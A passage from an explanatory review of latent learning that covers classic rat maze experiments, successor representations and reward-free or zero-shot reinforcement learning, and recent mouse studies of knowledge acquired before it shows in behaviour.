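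The two failures to reproduce Blodgett's own result, by Reynolds and by Meehl and MacCorquodale, are harder to dismiss. Croake blames dry food for both. He blames a failure by Denny and Davis on end boxes that looked too similar, and one by Maltzman on the distraction of a companion rat. Any of these explanations could be right, but Croake doesn't look as hard for flaws in the positive studies. A reader who accepts all his explanations will be more confident in latent learning than the experiments justify.

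### One maze with and without blind alleys

Philip Jensen's 1957 thesis investigated what rats learn while exploring. His supervisor, M. R. Denny, had helped develop elicitation theory, which requires neither reward nor a mental map. According to this theory, stimuli attract an animal less as exposure to them continues, so a rat confined in a dead end becomes less inclined to enter it. Any stimulus that comes just before a response also becomes more likely to trigger it. The layout of a maze forces rats to use the true path more than the blind alleys, so they get more practice at approaching the true path.

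Jensen built a maze of connected hexagons with movable wooden blocks. The experimental rats explored it for three hours on each of two days, while the control rats spent the same time in a smaller maze of the same kind. All the rats then made 16 runs to food over four days, and Jensen counted the stretches of alley they covered. When exploration ended, he took each rat out of the maze from wherever it was, so being removed could not systematically reward the true path.

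In the first study, with 21 rats, the blocks created six choice points with blind alleys. On the first test day, the explorers covered a median of about 11 stretches and the controls a median of about 16. This difference just missed statistical significance, but the differences on the other three days were significant. All the rats had already eaten in the small maze, so a food drive newly acquired at the test does not convincingly explain the explorers' advantage.

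In the second study, also with 21 rats, the blocks closed off the blind alleys during exploration, leaving only the true path open. Jensen opened the blind alleys for the test, and the explorers had no advantage. He warned against reading much into this, because the maze had changed so drastically between exploration and test that four rats refused to run.

The third study used 30 rats and no blocks. The maze had no blind alleys and offered many routes to the food. Again the explorers had no significant advantage on any day. On the first day they did somewhat worse, with a median of 20 stretches against about 15, though this difference was not significant either.

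The third result is a problem for Tolman. On his account, six hours in a maze should give a rat some kind of map, which should help it return to the food once it has found it. The maze wasn't too hard to learn, since with food present all the rats took less than ten minutes of running to shorten their routes about as much as in the other studies. Jensen concluded that elicitation theory fitted the three studies best, but learned avoidance of dead ends fits them almost as well, and MacCorquodale and Meehl had already attributed that avoidance to reinforcement.

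However, Jensen could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because each group had only 15 rats and individual rats' first-day medians ranged from about 10 stretches to more than 30. Earlier knowledge can also save less in a maze with many good routes. His results make it likely that avoiding dead ends accounts for much of the savings in ordinary mazes, but they don't show that rats learn nothing else.

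### What the textbooks claim

Introductory textbooks have mostly left this dispute out. Robert Jensen reviewed 48 of them, including 21 published since 1999, in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*. He found textbooks claiming that the experiments settled the matter and that behaviourists could not explain them. He also found textbooks treating the cognitive map as the only available explanation and rarely questioning whether it was valid. Other explanations existed, whatever their faults, including Hull's incentive and MacCorquodale and Meehl's conditioned drive.

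Robert Jensen also objected to the common description of Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who thought learning impossible without reinforcement. Both of Croake's works describe Skinner this way, so the error isn't confined to textbooks. Abramson (2013) complains in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution* that introductory books present only the most extreme behaviourist positions and leave out the neobehaviourists, a group that included Hull and Spence.

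Current teaching material repeats the overstatement. Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning*, an online course, says that Tolman's rats showed learning without reinforcement. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook caption, describes the late-fed rats of 1930 as having received no reinforcement before day 11. The experimenters withheld food in the maze, but they did not show that nothing else there was rewarding, and it is hard to see how any experiment could.

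The narrower claim that animals often learn a maze faster if they have first explored it without food has held up better. Buxton's and Philip Jensen's procedures make removal from a particular box an unlikely explanation for this. Rats can also learn where something is before they need it, although the evidence for this is more mixed.

Good evidence for that second ability came from a much later experiment without a maze. Stouffer (2006), in *The Neurobiology of Latent Learning in the Rat using Salt Appetite*, gave thirsty rats salt solution in one compartment and plain water in another, on alternate days for eight days. The rats had no shortage of salt during training, and they became attracted to the water compartment. Stouffer then offered them a choice between the compartments with no drinks in either. Those he had made short of both salt and water spent more time on the salt side. A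 general increase in drive would have strengthened their attraction to the water side, so they seem to have used an association between the salt and its compartment that they had not needed before. But the rats had been thirsty throughout training and both drinks relieved their thirst, so even this experiment does not show learning in the complete absence of reward.

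## Since 1993: how knowledge gained without reward turns into action

Stouffer's rats went to the salt side once they were short of salt, so they must have used something they had learned about the two compartments to choose between them. Tolman never specified how an animal would use its cognitive map to make such a choice. Reinforcement learning researchers have since worked out several procedures for doing so, precise enough to run on a computer and compare with the behaviour of rats and people.

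### Counting future visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, started from the idea that two places are alike if they lead to the same places. He proposed the *successor representation*, a table with one row and one column for each state, such as each place in a maze. The entry $M(s,s')$ is the number of visits the learner can expect to make to $s'$ after starting from $s$, with later visits counting for less. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* defines it as

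$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{I}(s_t = s') \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the learner is in $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The definition doesn't include reward.

Suppose a rat always walks down a corridor of four places, from A to D, where the run ends. The discount factor is 0.9. The rat starts in A, which counts as 1. It is in B one step later, which counts as 0.9, and so on.

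| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value of a place is the total discounted reward that the learner can expect from there on. To find it, the learner multiplies the expected visits to each place by the reward there and adds up the results:

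$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

While the corridor is empty, every value is 0, and the rat's behaviour may not show that it has learned anything. When the rat finds food worth 1 in D, the value of A immediately becomes 0.729. If the food later moves to B, the value of A becomes 0.9 without the rat learning anything new about the corridor. Changing from hunger to thirst also changes only the rewards, so the same table could in principle send a hungry rat left and a thirsty rat right in Spence and Lippitt's Y-maze. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) start counting one step later, which changes 0.729 to 0.81 but doesn't change which way the rat should go.

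A simpler learner stores only the values. After each step it adjusts the value of the place it has just left:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\left[R(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ controls the size of the adjustment. Even if $\alpha$ is 1, so that each new estimate replaces the old one, this learner needs four rewarded runs to give A a value. On the first run it finds the food, and D gets a value of 1. It passed through C before D had any value, so C gets a value of 0.9 only on the second run. B gets 0.81 on the third, and A gets 0.729 on the fourth.

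The successor table takes work too. Its learning rule has the same form, with visits in place of rewards:

$$M(s_t,s') \leftarrow M(s_t,s') + \alpha\left[\mathbb{I}(s_t = s') + \gamma M(s_{t+1},s') - M(s_t,s')\right]$$

If the table starts with zeros and $\alpha$ is again 1, the entry for A and D also takes four runs to reach 0.729, but the rat can make those runs while the corridor is empty. It learns as much as the beginner, mostly before the food arrives, which would explain why Blodgett's rats improved so much after one meal.

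Neuroscientists are interested in the similarity between the two rules because the quantity in brackets in the value rule resembles the brief responses of dopamine neurons. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) argue in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that the brain could produce much of its flexible behaviour through this kind of learning, without a separate system for planning.

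### Planning with a learned model

A learner can also record where each action leads and what reward each place holds, then calculate values only when it has to choose. In the corridor, it would start from the food in D and work backwards, getting 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Researchers call this *model-based planning*, where the model is the learner's record of the world.

Planning gives the same answer as the successor table but takes more computation at the moment of choice. Dolan and Dayan describe it as a search through a tree of possible futures, which soon requires unrealistic amounts of memory and computation as the tree gets deeper. Value iteration, a standard method, goes over the whole maze repeatedly until the values settle. By Carvalho and colleagues' formula, each pass through a maze with 1,000 places and four possible moves takes on the order of 4 million steps. With a successor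 table, the learner can find the value of one place with 1,000 multiplications.

Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor table as a compilation of the one-step model. If $T$ is the table of one-step transitions under the learner's usual behaviour, then, counting from the present place,

$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the table for staying put. Compiling the steps in this way loses some detail. From the entry 0.729, a learner can't tell that the way from A to D goes through C.

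When only the reward changes, both kinds of learner can respond immediately, so an ordinary latent learning experiment can't distinguish them. Dolan and Dayan describe a human version by Gläscher and colleagues, who taught people which choices led to which states and then told them what each state was worth. People chose well from the beginning, and Dolan and Dayan conclude that only model-based control could have produced this. The result rules out a learner that stores only values, but not one with a successor table, which would also have chosen well.

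Changing the route separates a planner from a learner with a successor table. Russek and colleagues sort Tolman's experiments into latent learning tests, which changed the reward, and detour tests, which changed the route. Suppose an experimenter carries the rat to C, where it discovers that the way forward now leads to an empty room instead of D. A planner corrects that one step in its record, and the value of A falls to 0. A learner with a successor table corrects only the row for C. The row for A still contains 0.729 for D, so when the rat is back at A, it will set off for food it can no longer reach. It has to walk the corridor again to correct the other rows.

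Russek and colleagues also show that a learner can update its table by replaying remembered steps while it rests. Animals that fail after a route change may be relying on a plain successor table, while those that succeed may be planning or using a table updated through replay.

### How exploration affects the table

The successor table depends on how the learner behaves, because it counts the visits the learner expects to make. If the rat in the corridor turns back half the time at B and C, the entry for A and D drops from 0.729 to about 0.46. This does little harm, since the values still rise towards the food.

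Other habits cause larger errors. Suppose B also has a door to a side room, which the rat looked into once but has walked past ever since. The rat's entry for visits from A to the side room is now close to 0. If an experimenter then carries the rat to B and it finds food in the side room, the value of A hardly changes. A planner choosing at A between this corridor and another alley would take the food into account, but this rat would give it almost no weight, although it could find its way there.

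Two experiments suggest that the way rats explore a maze affects how well they later learn it. Karn and Porter published the first in 1946 (a recent account calls it Karn and Munn's). In *targeted pre-exposure*, one group explored a maze on five consecutive days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the empty place where the food would later be. In *continuous pre-exposure*, another group explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed the rats from wherever they happened to be. Three other groups did not explore the maze, though two of them spent time getting used to confinement. The targeted group later learned best and the continuous group second best, but the differences were not statistically significant according to Croake's review, so this is weak evidence.

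Sutherland and Linggard reported the second experiment in 1982. Their rats had to swim to a hidden platform. Before the test, the experimenters repeatedly exposed one group to the platform in its correct place and another to a platform in the wrong place (*mistargeted pre-exposure*). A third group had experienced a different pool in another room. The first group found the platform quickly in the test. The mistargeted rats were initially slower than the third group, but overtook them after learning the correct place. They seem to have learned something useful about the pool as well as the wrong location for the platform. But reaching a platform is a relief to a swimming rat, so their early errors could also come from a rewarded habit.

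Menezes, Zeng and Cheng tried to reproduce these patterns in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*. They simulated agents that used a neural network to approximate the successor table, in a 10-by-10 grid and in a copy of Tolman's 14-unit maze. The agents with pre-exposure had 50 trials without reward and then 50 with a reward at the goal, and the others had only the rewarded trials. Agents with any kind of pre-exposure generally reached the goal sooner than agents with none, and the targeted agents learned fastest. In one version of the grid, the mistargeted agents did worst of all in the first few rewarded trials, as Sutherland and Linggard's rats had.

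To explain the differences, Menezes and colleagues compared the agents' tables at the end of exploration with those of agents that had fully learned the task. Near the goal, the targeted agents' tables already matched these most closely. Because the targeted agents' trials had always ended at the goal, their tables predicted frequent visits to it, even from far away. These tables resemble Tolman's strip maps, which are most useful along a familiar route. The same bias may explain why the targeted agents made slightly fewer errors before any reward, as the unfed rats of 1930 did.

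Some of the targeted agents' advantage may come from replay rather than from where they explored. In the targeted and mistargeted designs, but not in the continuous design, the program repeatedly replayed a step from the end point to itself, to imitate the time that rats spent shut in a goal box. When Menezes and colleagues removed or disabled these replay updates, agents learned slowly or not at all.

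Menezes and colleagues also tested an agent called Dyna-DQN, which they classify as model-based, and found that the type of pre-exposure did not affect it. This fits their view that the successor table is responsible. But they report that the agent failed to build a model of the maze's transitions during exploration, so the result is weak evidence about what a competent planner would do.

One-way doors also changed the results. In Daub's experiment, pre-exposed rats had a clear advantage over beginners only when the maze had no doors. In the simulation, with at most 500 steps per trial, agents that explored and were tested without doors failed to master Tolman's maze. Successor agents that had explored with doors later mastered the same maze without them, because the doors had kept them moving forward during exploration, which gave them a better table.

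### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people have more trouble adapting to changed routes than to changed rewards. People first learned which of several sequences of states led to the most reward. They then started partway along the sequences and found that either the rewards or the connections between states had changed. Finally they chose again from the beginning, which they had not visited since the change. They adapted somewhat to changed routes, but better to changed rewards. The researchers concluded that people combine a successor table with some planning.

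Another possible explanation is that people plan but learn about routes more slowly than about rewards. A second experiment tested this by putting a large reward in a state that people had learned to avoid. People didn't need to learn anything new about routes, but a table based on their previous choices would contain few visits to that state. They had about as much trouble as they did with changed routes, which supported the successor table.

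The newest test did not reproduce this second result. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, gave 520 drinkers a similar task online, set in a virtual bar or apartment. The group to compare with 2017 is the 130 low-risk drinkers who searched the apartment for hidden cash. They had 24 trials to learn the best of four paths, then nine trials that started partway along, during which something changed. In five probe trials that started at the beginning of the paths, they chose a path without finding out whether it was the best one.

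These people adapted well when a reward changed. When the route changed, they switched paths no more often than in a control condition where switching had no benefit. But they also adapted well when the new reward was in a state they had learned to avoid.

To account for this, Musial and colleagues suggest that people built their tables as if they had chosen paths at random, perhaps during the first four trials, when the task made them try each path once. Such a table fitted the data somewhat better than a planner that learns about routes more slowly. People also responded faster after route changes than after reward changes, although a planner should need time to work out a new route. Even so, Musial and colleagues cannot rule out the slower-learning planner, and they arrived at the random-path explanation only after seeing the results. The 2017 experiment's evidence against that planner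 was the result that failed to recur. Even if people use a successor table, *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* points out that nobody yet knows how they acquire it.

People and animals may not need to learn the whole table from experience. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (Bakermans, Warren and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, combines reusable pieces of knowledge such as "there is a wall to the east" and "the reward is three steps north". In the paper's simulation, an agent explored a new environment and recorded a wall before it found any reward. After finding the reward, it could choose correctly on its first visit to places behind the wall. An agent that began recording only after finding the reward had to rediscover the wall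 first.

This is latent learning of a layout, but it relies on earlier training. Bakermans and colleagues had already trained a network on the correct actions for many arrangements of walls and rewards, so the agent only had to explore to learn which arrangement it was in. An adult rat might similarly rely on earlier learning, since it has spent its life among walls.

### Exploring once for any goal

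If a rat leaves much of a maze unexplored, neither planning nor a successor table will help it find food there. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked how much exploration a learner needs to prepare for any goal. They consider an environment with $S$ states, $A$ possible actions in each and episodes of $H$ steps. The learner first explores without receiving rewards. It then stops exploring and receives a reward function, which specifies what each action is worth in each state. It must use only its records to find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

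They prove that one algorithm can do this for any number of reward functions, even if an opponent chooses each one after seeing how the learner handled the others. The algorithm succeeds with probability at least $1-p$, for any $p$ above 0 that the user chooses. When $\epsilon$ is small, the number of episodes it needs is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

The algorithm explores without a task reward, using rewards it generates itself. For each state and each time step, it sets a reward of one point for being in that state at that time, and it uses an existing learning method to find policies that score well. It then picks among these policies at random, records what happens, and uses the records to estimate where each action leads. When it is later given a task reward function, it plans with those estimates.

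Some states are so hard to reach that no learner could collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state $\delta$-significant if some policy reaches it with probability at least $\delta$, and they let the learner ignore the rest. If $\delta$ is one in 100,000, the learner can ignore a room that even the best policy reaches only once in a million attempts, because a reward there could hardly affect the expected total.

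Jin and colleagues prove that any algorithm that prepares for every goal needs a number of episodes at least proportional to $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$, whereas a learner that knows its one goal in advance needs about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$. The difference is a factor of $S$, so in a maze with 100 places, preparing for any goal takes roughly 100 times as much exploration as preparing for food in a known place. A learner with one goal only has to estimate one number per action, for how good that action is, while a learner preparing for any goal has to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each of the 100 places.

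By the same arithmetic, general exploration takes less experience than starting from scratch for each goal once the learner will face more than about 100 different goals. Jin and colleagues' own algorithm may need more goals than that before it saves experience, because the amount its guarantee requires grows faster with the length of an episode. The guarantee doesn't cover a random walk, which can take exponentially long to reach a distant corner.

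The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of states, so the theorem is of little direct use to a robot with a camera, which may never see the same image twice. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) therefore describes each combination of state and action by a list of $d$ features and assumes that rewards and transitions depend linearly on them. According to *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020), the number of episodes is then on the order of $d^3H^6\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$, where $\delta$ is now the permitted probability of failure. It no longer depends on the number of states, but the features must be good enough for the linear assumption to hold.

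### Agents that receive a goal only after training

Jin and colleagues' learner still has to plan after it receives a goal. *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* tries to remove that step too. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as pretraining an agent to solve any task in an environment without further training or planning. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses the term *behavioral foundation model* for an agent that trains on records without rewards and can then immediately produce nearly optimal behaviour for a wide range of goals.

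A leading method is the *forward-backward representation*, which compresses the successor table. For 10,000 places, the full table has 100 million entries. If each place instead has two lists of 50 numbers, one describing where it leads and the other describing it as a destination, a million numbers are enough. The method multiplies the two lists together to estimate the expected visits. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a low-rank decomposition. With actions included, it looks like this:

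$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$$

The forward map $F$ describes the futures that follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the backward map $B$ describes each destination. The vector $z$ is a short list of numbers that encodes a goal, and $\pi_z$ is the policy for that goal. To find the value of an action, the agent again multiplies expected visits by rewards:

$$Q(s,a) \approx \sum_{s'} F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,R(s') = F(s,a,z)^\top z, \qquad \text{where } z = \sum_{s'} B(s')\,R(s')$$

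When someone supplies a reward function, the agent computes $z$ once, usually from a sample of states. It then takes, in each state, the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

During pretraining, the agent practises with many values of $z$, although nobody has set a task. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the training rule, which extends Dayan's: the visits predicted from one state should match a visit to the next state plus the discounted visits predicted from there. Each $z$ has its own policy and predictions, so the agent depends less than the rat in the corridor on how it behaved while exploring. It still needs records that cover the relevant parts of the environment.

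Because of compression, "any task" in practice means any task that the backward map can represent. If two reward functions produce the same $z$, the agent behaves identically for both. If the map gives two rooms the same description, no reward function can make the agent prefer one to the other.

*BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the method to humanoid robots. The agent practises in a simulator without task rewards and also learns from unlabelled recordings of human movement. After this training, users can give it a movement to follow or a reward to maximise, and it responds without learning anything further. The training also pushes the agent's behaviour towards the recorded movements, which makes the problem easier than the one Jin and colleagues studied, where the learner had to be ready even for goals that nobody would think of.

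Forward-backward agents can also fail by imitating the recorded behaviour instead of shifting towards better actions. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that biased value estimates may cause this. The paper proposes more expressive networks for $F$ and $B$ and reports better zero-shot performance. Finding the right $z$ is also difficult. Some methods fit it to the rewards by linear regression, and *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explores alternatives. According to *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), an agent can also adjust quickly to a new task with a little practice in the environment. This is no longer zero-shot, but pretraining still speeds up learning, as exploration did for Haney's rats.

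Agents may not need to learn successor tables during pretraining. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* tests a simpler objective, in which a network learns to describe each state in a way that lets it predict the description of the next. This works badly on its own because the descriptions tend to become alike, which makes them easy to predict but loses the differences between states. Adding a penalty that keeps the descriptions distinct makes the agents competitive with those that learn from long-run visits.

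## Since 2019: measuring what mice know before they show it

An animal can learn a successor table long before its choices change, so an experimenter who only counts errors cannot tell when it learned. Blodgett revealed his rats' knowledge by adding food. Recent experimenters have also done this by taking reward away for a few trials in the middle of training, and some have recorded from thousands of brain cells while mice learn.

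### Probe trials in the middle of training

In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge* (2019), Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues trained 14 thirsty mice to lick a tube for water after one tone and not to lick after another. Each day the researchers also ran 20 to 40 probe trials with the tube removed.

Between the 1,500th and 2,000th trials, the mice seemed to have learned only to lick when they heard a tone. With the tube in place, they licked after 96% of the right tones and 81% of the wrong ones. In probe trials, without the tube, they licked the air after 93% of the right tones and only 19% of the wrong ones. When the tube came back, they again licked after most wrong tones, so the probe trials had not taught them the difference.

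The tube itself might have tempted the mice to lick. In a second version of the task, mice pressed a lever, and in both kinds of trial the tube stayed out of reach until water was due. Freely moving rats learned that a tone meant food unless a light came first, and Kuchibhotla and colleagues measured how much of the next five seconds the rats spent at the food cup. The table gives results from early in training.

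| Response | Right signal, reward available | Wrong signal, reward available | Right signal, probe | Wrong signal, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice licking | 96% | 81% | 93% | 19% |
| Mice pressing a lever | 95% | 80% | 87% | 38% |
| Rats' time at the food cup | 61% | 50% | 70% | 31% |

The probe trials also show when the mice learned. In the first 500 trials, mice could not tell the tones apart with or without the tube. The seven mice that the researchers followed throughout reached expert level after an average of 1,765 trials when measured in probe trials, but 4,728 when measured in ordinary trials, with water available. The mice also differed much less from one another on the probe measure, where the fastest needed 1,348 trials and the slowest 2,332, compared with 2,187 and 8,838 in ordinary trials. Much of the apparent difference in how fast mice learn may therefore be a difference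 in how soon they act on what they have learned.

The mice earned water throughout training, so this is not latent learning in the strict sense. The reward seems to have helped them learn but also kept them from showing what they knew, whereas Blodgett's rats showed what they knew only after they got a reward. Kuchibhotla and colleagues suggest that water within reach makes a thirsty mouse impulsive, or that the mouse is exploring. They also calculate that early in training, licking at everything collects the most water, so it can be a sensible strategy.

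### Hidden knowledge or a weaker urge to act

*Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues, 2022) tested a less exciting explanation on 60 people. The participants saw twelve unfamiliar computer-made figures, one at a time, and had to learn which six to press a button for. A correct press won two cents and a wrong one lost two cents. In five blocks of 36 trials, the experimenters removed the feedback and told people to carry on as before.

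People also told the figures apart better without feedback. But they pressed less for both kinds of figure, with correct presses falling by 8 percentage points and wrong presses by 15. Kurtenbach and colleagues then compared four models of how people chose. In the best one, people relied on what they had learned to the same extent throughout, but were less inclined to press when there was no feedback. It did modestly better than a model with no change. A model in which people followed their knowledge more closely without feedback did worst.

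It may seem odd that a general drop in pressing could make anyone more accurate. It can, because of the shape of the curve that turns a tendency $x$ into a chance of responding:

$$P(\text{press}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose $x$ is 3 for a right figure and 0.5 for a wrong one, so the chances of pressing are 95% and 62%. If $x$ then falls by 1 for both figures, the chances become 88% and 38%. The gap has grown from 33 points to 50, although neither what the person knows nor how they use it has changed. It grows because the curve is flat near the top, so a response that is almost certain becomes only slightly less likely.

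The same arithmetic fits the mice less well. To bring licking after wrong tones down from 81% to 19%, both tendencies would have to fall by 2.9. That would have cut licking after right tones from 96% to about 57%, but the mice still licked after 93% of right tones. This calculation isn't decisive, because it uses averages over many mice, and if mice missed a few right tones through inattention, their real tendency to lick could have been far stronger than 96% implies. However, Kuchibhotla and colleagues tried a uniform shift in their own model, and it fitted the animals' behaviour worse than a change in the strength of learned inhibition, which mainly affects licking after the wrong tone.

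The two accounts disagree less than they appear to, because both imply that the mice knew the difference between the tones. If the mice had not learned it, a weaker urge to lick would have reduced their responses to both tones by the same amount, but they responded at 93% to one and 19% to the other. The accounts differ on why the mice ignored the difference when water was available. Either the reward interfered with their use of that knowledge, or it just added an urge to lick at everything.

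Testing a prediction by Kurtenbach and colleagues could settle this. In their task and the mouse task, only a response can bring a reward or any information, which favours responding. They expect removing reward to bring no benefit in a task that favours neither response, and to worsen performance in one that favours holding back. One suitable test would have mice lick to the left after one tone and to the right after the other, and show them the outcome of both options every time. A general urge to lick would favour neither side, so it could not explain any improvement in probe trials.

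Some earlier evidence comes from a 1984 experiment in which Holland and Lamarre trained rats to press a lever for sucrose, then taught them that a tone meant a shock unless a light had come first. Frightened rats stop pressing. When Kuchibhotla and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that in trials without shocks the rats pressed more during the safe tone and about as much as before during the dangerous one. Neither a weaker urge to act nor a general loss of fear seems to explain this, because the first should have reduced pressing and the second should have increased it during the dangerous tone too. These rats had already finished their training, though, so the result provides little evidence about knowledge that is hidden early on.

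Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge without removing the reward. Moore and Kuchibhotla report that mice start to hesitate before licking at the wrong tone well before they stop licking at it. A record of only "lick" or "no lick" misses this hesitation. They also concede that in probe trials the animal can show what it knows only through a response it learned for a reward.

### What the auditory cortex contributes

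Because an animal's performance improves gradually as it learns, neuroscientists have usually assumed that the sensory areas of its cortex, the brain's outer layer, change gradually too. But if mice learn early what the tones mean, the cells that change at the same pace as performance may not be the ones responsible for that learning.

Drieu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*, used the two-tone task to find out what the auditory cortex does. They bred mice with inhibitory brain cells that fire under blue light, so shining the light on the auditory cortex silenced it. They silenced it in eight of these mice on 90% of the rewarded trials. Eight control mice received the light but lacked the light-sensitive cells. The researchers never silenced the cortex in probe trials, so poor performance there would mean that a mouse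 had learned less, not that silencing was impairing it at that moment.

The mice with a silenced auditory cortex learned more slowly by this measure. Silencing the visual cortex instead did not impair performance. Once mice had mastered the task, they no longer needed the auditory cortex. Four mice trained with it intact performed just as well when the researchers silenced it for the first time after the mice had become experts. Drieu and colleagues suggest that the auditory cortex may help deeper brain structures learn the task, and that those structures then take over.

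They also imaged the activity of thousands of cells in eight other mice, five of which learned the task while three only heard the tones. From the first day, the cells' activity was enough to tell the two tones apart, and training did not improve this, so the mice could already hear the difference and had to learn what the tones meant. Within tens of trials, one group of cells began to signal that a reward was coming. This signal faded once the mice were experts, and silencing the cortex when the signal normally appeared impaired the fast learning. A separate group of cells was active when mice held back from licking, and it drove the slower improvement in rewarded trials.

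The two groups of cells are good evidence that learning the rule and acting on it are separate processes in the brain. They don't rule out Kurtenbach's explanation, since the cells that hold back licking might control a general urge to lick. Johns Hopkins OneNeuro (2025), the neuroscience site of the researchers' university, goes further and describes some of the mice's apparent mistakes as tests of the limits of their knowledge. That is possible, but an impulsive mouse would make the same mistakes. The site also says the researchers expect their findings to hold for humans, but the experiment with the twelve figures gives some reason to doubt this.

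### One night in a labyrinth

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave mice a problem closer to life in a burrow than learning about two tones over thousands of trials. They connected a cage to a dark maze of corridors with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, and left each mouse alone with it for seven hours. Ten mice were thirsty and could get water only at one of the dead ends. Another ten had food and water in the cage and none in the maze.

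All ten thirsty mice found the water within 2,000 seconds. The direct route from the entrance takes six correct choices, each among three options, and the mice learned to follow it reliably after about ten drinks. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that this is about a thousand times as fast as mice learn standard two-choice tasks. The mice were not just following a scent trail. After four of them had learned the route, the researchers rotated the maze 180 degrees, and three of the four went to the correct place on their next visit without first trying the spot where a trail would have led.

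At least five of the ten thirsty mice improved abruptly. One found the water after 75 seconds and, at 1,380 seconds, began collecting it five times as often. At 2,070 seconds, it suddenly began to make long, direct trips to the water from distant parts of the maze about five times as often, though its rate of drinking did not change. The mouse seems to have learned much of the layout by then and started to use it, but its behaviour could also have changed suddenly because its knowledge did.

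The ten mice with water at home are the closest to Blodgett's unfed rats. They had no obvious reward in the maze, but they explored it thoroughly and in much the same way as the thirsty mice, spending 44% of the night there compared with 47% for the thirsty mice. Simple rules about which way to turn at the next junction explained most of this exploration, so it didn't require a memory of the whole maze. Rosenberg and colleagues did not later make these mice thirsty and give them water in the maze, so their experiment doesn't show how much the exploration would have helped them.

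### Ten days of corridors without water

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) did run the later test in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, after a large study of how unrewarded experience affects the brain. Mice ran on a floating ball, surrounded by screens showing a virtual corridor. Photographs of natural textures covered the walls, for example leaves in one corridor and circles in another. One group could get water in one of the two corridors. A second group, which was not thirsty and got no water there, ran through the same corridors for similar periods. A third group ran past plain stripes (gratings).

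The researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 cells at a time across the visual cortex, before and after about two weeks of this. They counted the cells that responded clearly more to one corridor than to the other. In visual areas towards the middle of the brain, the number of these cells rose substantially in the mice that were learning for water, and by a similar amount in the mice that never got any. It did not rise in the mice that had seen gratings. Those mice had also run, been handled and spent time in virtual reality, so these experiences can't explain the change.

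The brain also learned finer distinctions without reward. Zhong and colleagues added a third corridor, which had no water and showed a different part of the same photograph of leaves on its walls. The trained mice licked there at first and later stopped. More cells in the same middle areas came to distinguish the two leaf corridors, and the same happened in the untrained mice, which got no water in either corridor. If the cells had been tracking the mouse's position, they would have fired in the same order in both leaf corridors, but they did not. They seem to have learned what the walls looked like, which is less than Tolman meant by a map.

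One signal did depend on reward. In visual areas nearer the front of the brain, some cells became active in the corridor with water and stopped firing when the water arrived. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick, so licking alone can't explain it. Zhong and colleagues found this signal only in the trained mice and think it may help an animal learn a task from reward.

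*Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* points to a similar division. It compared trained mice with six untrained ones that saw the same moving patterns but got water at random. In the untrained mice, cells in the visual system and parts of the midbrain responded to changes in the patterns' speed. Cells in regions more closely involved in action (the motor areas of the frontal cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum) responded to these changes only in trained mice.

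For the behavioural test, Zhong and colleagues used 23 new mice. Eleven ran through the textured corridors for ten days without reward, seven ran through corridors with gratings, and five had no such experience. All 23 then trained for five days in two textured corridors, only one of which had water. The water came automatically on the first day, and after that the mice had to lick for it.

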